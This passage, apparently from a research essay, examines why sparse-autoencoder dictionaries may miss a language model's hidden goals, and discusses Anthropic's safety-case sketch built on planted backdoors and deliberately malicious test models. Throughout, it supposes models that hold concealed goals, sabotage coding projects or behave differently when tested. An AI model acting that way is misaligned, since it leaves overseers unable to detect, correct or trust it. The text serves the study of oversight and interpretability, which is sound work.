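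Experiments on artificial data also suggest that dictionaries miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 known features and gave each dictionary room for exactly that many. When all the features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, it recovered only 43%, and all four designs tested found almost nothing but the most common features. Standard tests might not reveal this problem. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept some dictionaries' directions close to their random starting values, and these dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

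A dictionary can miss a very common concept too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, training on reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a model pursued a goal in every conversation with a user, and only then. A dictionary trained only on such conversations might combine the goal and the assistant persona in one feature. An inspector would then label that feature "assistant" and ignore it.

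### What the reconstruction leaves out

Each of the three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. (The share of dead features in the largest one was also 65%, but the two figures are unrelated.) Explained variance is one minus the average squared reconstruction error, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{\text{average of } |\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

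where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore missing from the reconstruction. Claude's later layers could still use it, because they read the whole activation.

These percentages are shares of variance, not of concepts. A concept that accounts for a tenth of the variance on one token in a million, and is absent from the rest, contributes about one ten-millionth of the total variance. A dictionary could therefore omit a thousand such concepts and lose only 0.01 percentage points. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that published figures for what dictionaries leave out, often called "dark matter", are not interchangeable, because some are shares of variance and others are shares of prompts or of paths through a model.

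Gao and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-4's predictions instead. They replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their dictionary of 16 million latents and let the later layers run as usual. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

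In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in the most advanced models might require billions or trillions of features. When GPT-4 ran on only what the features in OpenAI's autoencoder captured, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. That loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether the features miss anything an inspector would worry about. But a model trained with that much compute can still write fluently, so what is missing may include the more sophisticated abilities that made GPT-4 better than smaller models.

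A high score can be even less informative when one direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten open models, because a few dimensions had extremely large values. Their dictionaries reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but did worse on the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training reduced the unexplained portion by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models where they tried it. The dictionaries were small and trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones might do better.

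Because of the dominant direction, which features seemed most important also depended on chance. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The problem largely disappeared in dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, which Anthropic used, so it may be more serious for TopK dictionaries like OpenAI's. Still, many ordinary features also differed between dictionaries, so scanning a model with several dictionaries might reveal a goal that one missed.

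Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, though perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that their trends fitted much better if they assumed some error would remain at any size. This may be because activations contain noise or other structure that doesn't break down into sparse features.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, using larger dictionaries with the same number of active features left the size of the remainder about the same. A new dictionary trained on the remainder produced less interpretable features, which suggests that the remainder contains fewer undiscovered features. But the remainder still affected the model's predictions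 in proportion to its size, so an inspector can't dismiss it.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. If a small dictionary misses a goal because it describes the relevant activations badly, switching to a larger one may help less than the auditor expects.

Even an autoencoder with low reconstruction error may miss features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with overlapping concepts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none recovered the full set of true features. The median cosine similarity between a learned direction and the closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for a match. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that autoencoders underestimate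 features that overlap with many others and can lose some entirely.

### Other layers and the cost of covering them

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained their large dictionaries on a single layer of the model. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, because nothing in training requires a model to compute a feature in one place. In an 80-layer model, a dictionary trained at layer 40 could capture a feature that layers 10 and 20 write together, but only part of one that layers 30 and 50 write together. It would also miss any plan the model formed only after layer 40.

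Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude has and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They believed that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training Claude, and they called this untenable without more efficient algorithms.

This follows from their rule about rare concepts. If a dictionary must process a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so a dictionary 80 times as large would need 80 times as much text and 6,400 times as much compute. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the text needed grew more slowly, as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, the larger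 dictionary would need about 1,400 times as much compute, though they expected the trend to break down at some size. Both compute figures are for one layer.

Both groups suggested dividing a dictionary into specialised parts and running only a few of them on each token. In 2025, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku that covered every layer, but it had 30 million features in total, slightly fewer than the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had for one layer.

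### Inputs unlike the training text

The hoped-for "test set for safety" depends on dictionaries working on inputs that nobody anticipated when training them. Templeton and colleagues found that features transferred from text to images and from abstract discussion to concrete cases. They also found several features active across many prompts in Claude's conversation format, although the dictionaries' training text contained no conversations in that format.

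These results show that a feature learned in one setting can work in another. A clean scan is reassuring only if the dictionary also has features for whatever is new in the second setting. A picture of the Golden Gate Bridge activates a feature learned from text, but a visual pattern that no text describes might have no feature. The dictionary could likewise lack features for things that appear only in conversations. Claude learned to be an assistant by training on conversations, and a goal it acquired in that training might be active only when it is acting as an assistant. Google DeepMind's dictionaries did better in its later test on harmful requests after further training on chat conversations.

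The length of the text matters too. A model that sabotages a programming project might form its plan after reading thousands of tokens of code and instructions, far more than the 64-token passages that Gao and colleagues used. Features can also fail after much smaller changes, as when the living-room feature missed the French phrase. If that had been a warning feature, a scan of French conversations would have shown no warning.

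### What a safety case would have to establish

In late 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use. They covered future models that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to behave differently when they know someone is testing them. One sketch relied on dictionary learning. Its central claim was that if a model reasoned in a concerning way often enough to cause a bad outcome, the developers' features would detect that reasoning with high probability. For that to be true, r in the auditor's calculation would have to be close to 1.

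To support that claim, the developers would train dictionaries on every layer, list concepts related to sabotage, and have a weaker model label all the features. They would then monitor the most worrying features during use and keep them out of the model's training.

The developers would also test the method on three models that researchers had deliberately made malicious. At least one warning feature would have to be active every time these models misbehaved, but not in harmless situations, and switching the warning features off would have to prevent the misbehavior. The 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet fell well short of this, since it covered only one layer and the researchers did not publish a test of switching off the secrecy feature.

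Catching all three malicious models would still be weak evidence of a high r. A method that catches only 37% of hidden goals would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that a method catches at least 95%, researchers would need 59 successes in a row. The planted goals would also have to resemble those that arise by accident, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may not. Its sketch adds a contest in which one team tries to build a malicious model that another team's inspection misses, but does not specify how many rounds the inspectors would have to win.

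The sketch also proposes a way to deal with missing features. Developers would plant backdoors, which are bad behaviors that appear only in a specific context, and measure how many training examples each one takes. They would also measure how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a feature. If a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 100, a dictionary trained on somewhat more than a tenth of the model's training text would probably include a feature for the backdoor. If a backdoor takes only 50, even training the dictionary on all of the text would not be enough. Anthropic expected accidental bad goals to need more examples than deliberate backdoors, so a dictionary that could find the backdoors should find those goals too. But Anthropic also wrote that the problem of missing features "seems hard to deal with", and that the experiments might show that ruling out missing features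 was impractical.

A feature for intending harm might also be active whenever a model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. A model's representations might also change during a long task until the features no longer fit them. Anthropic wrote in its post that none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

A year later, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed models the company had deployed and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models' misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. The 60-page report considers nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, and Bowman (2025) discusses the six months of work behind it in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The report's conclusion is about what the models are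 likely to do, not whether they have hidden goals. A developer could reach such a conclusion without reading a model's goals, for example by showing that the model couldn't do serious damage without someone noticing.
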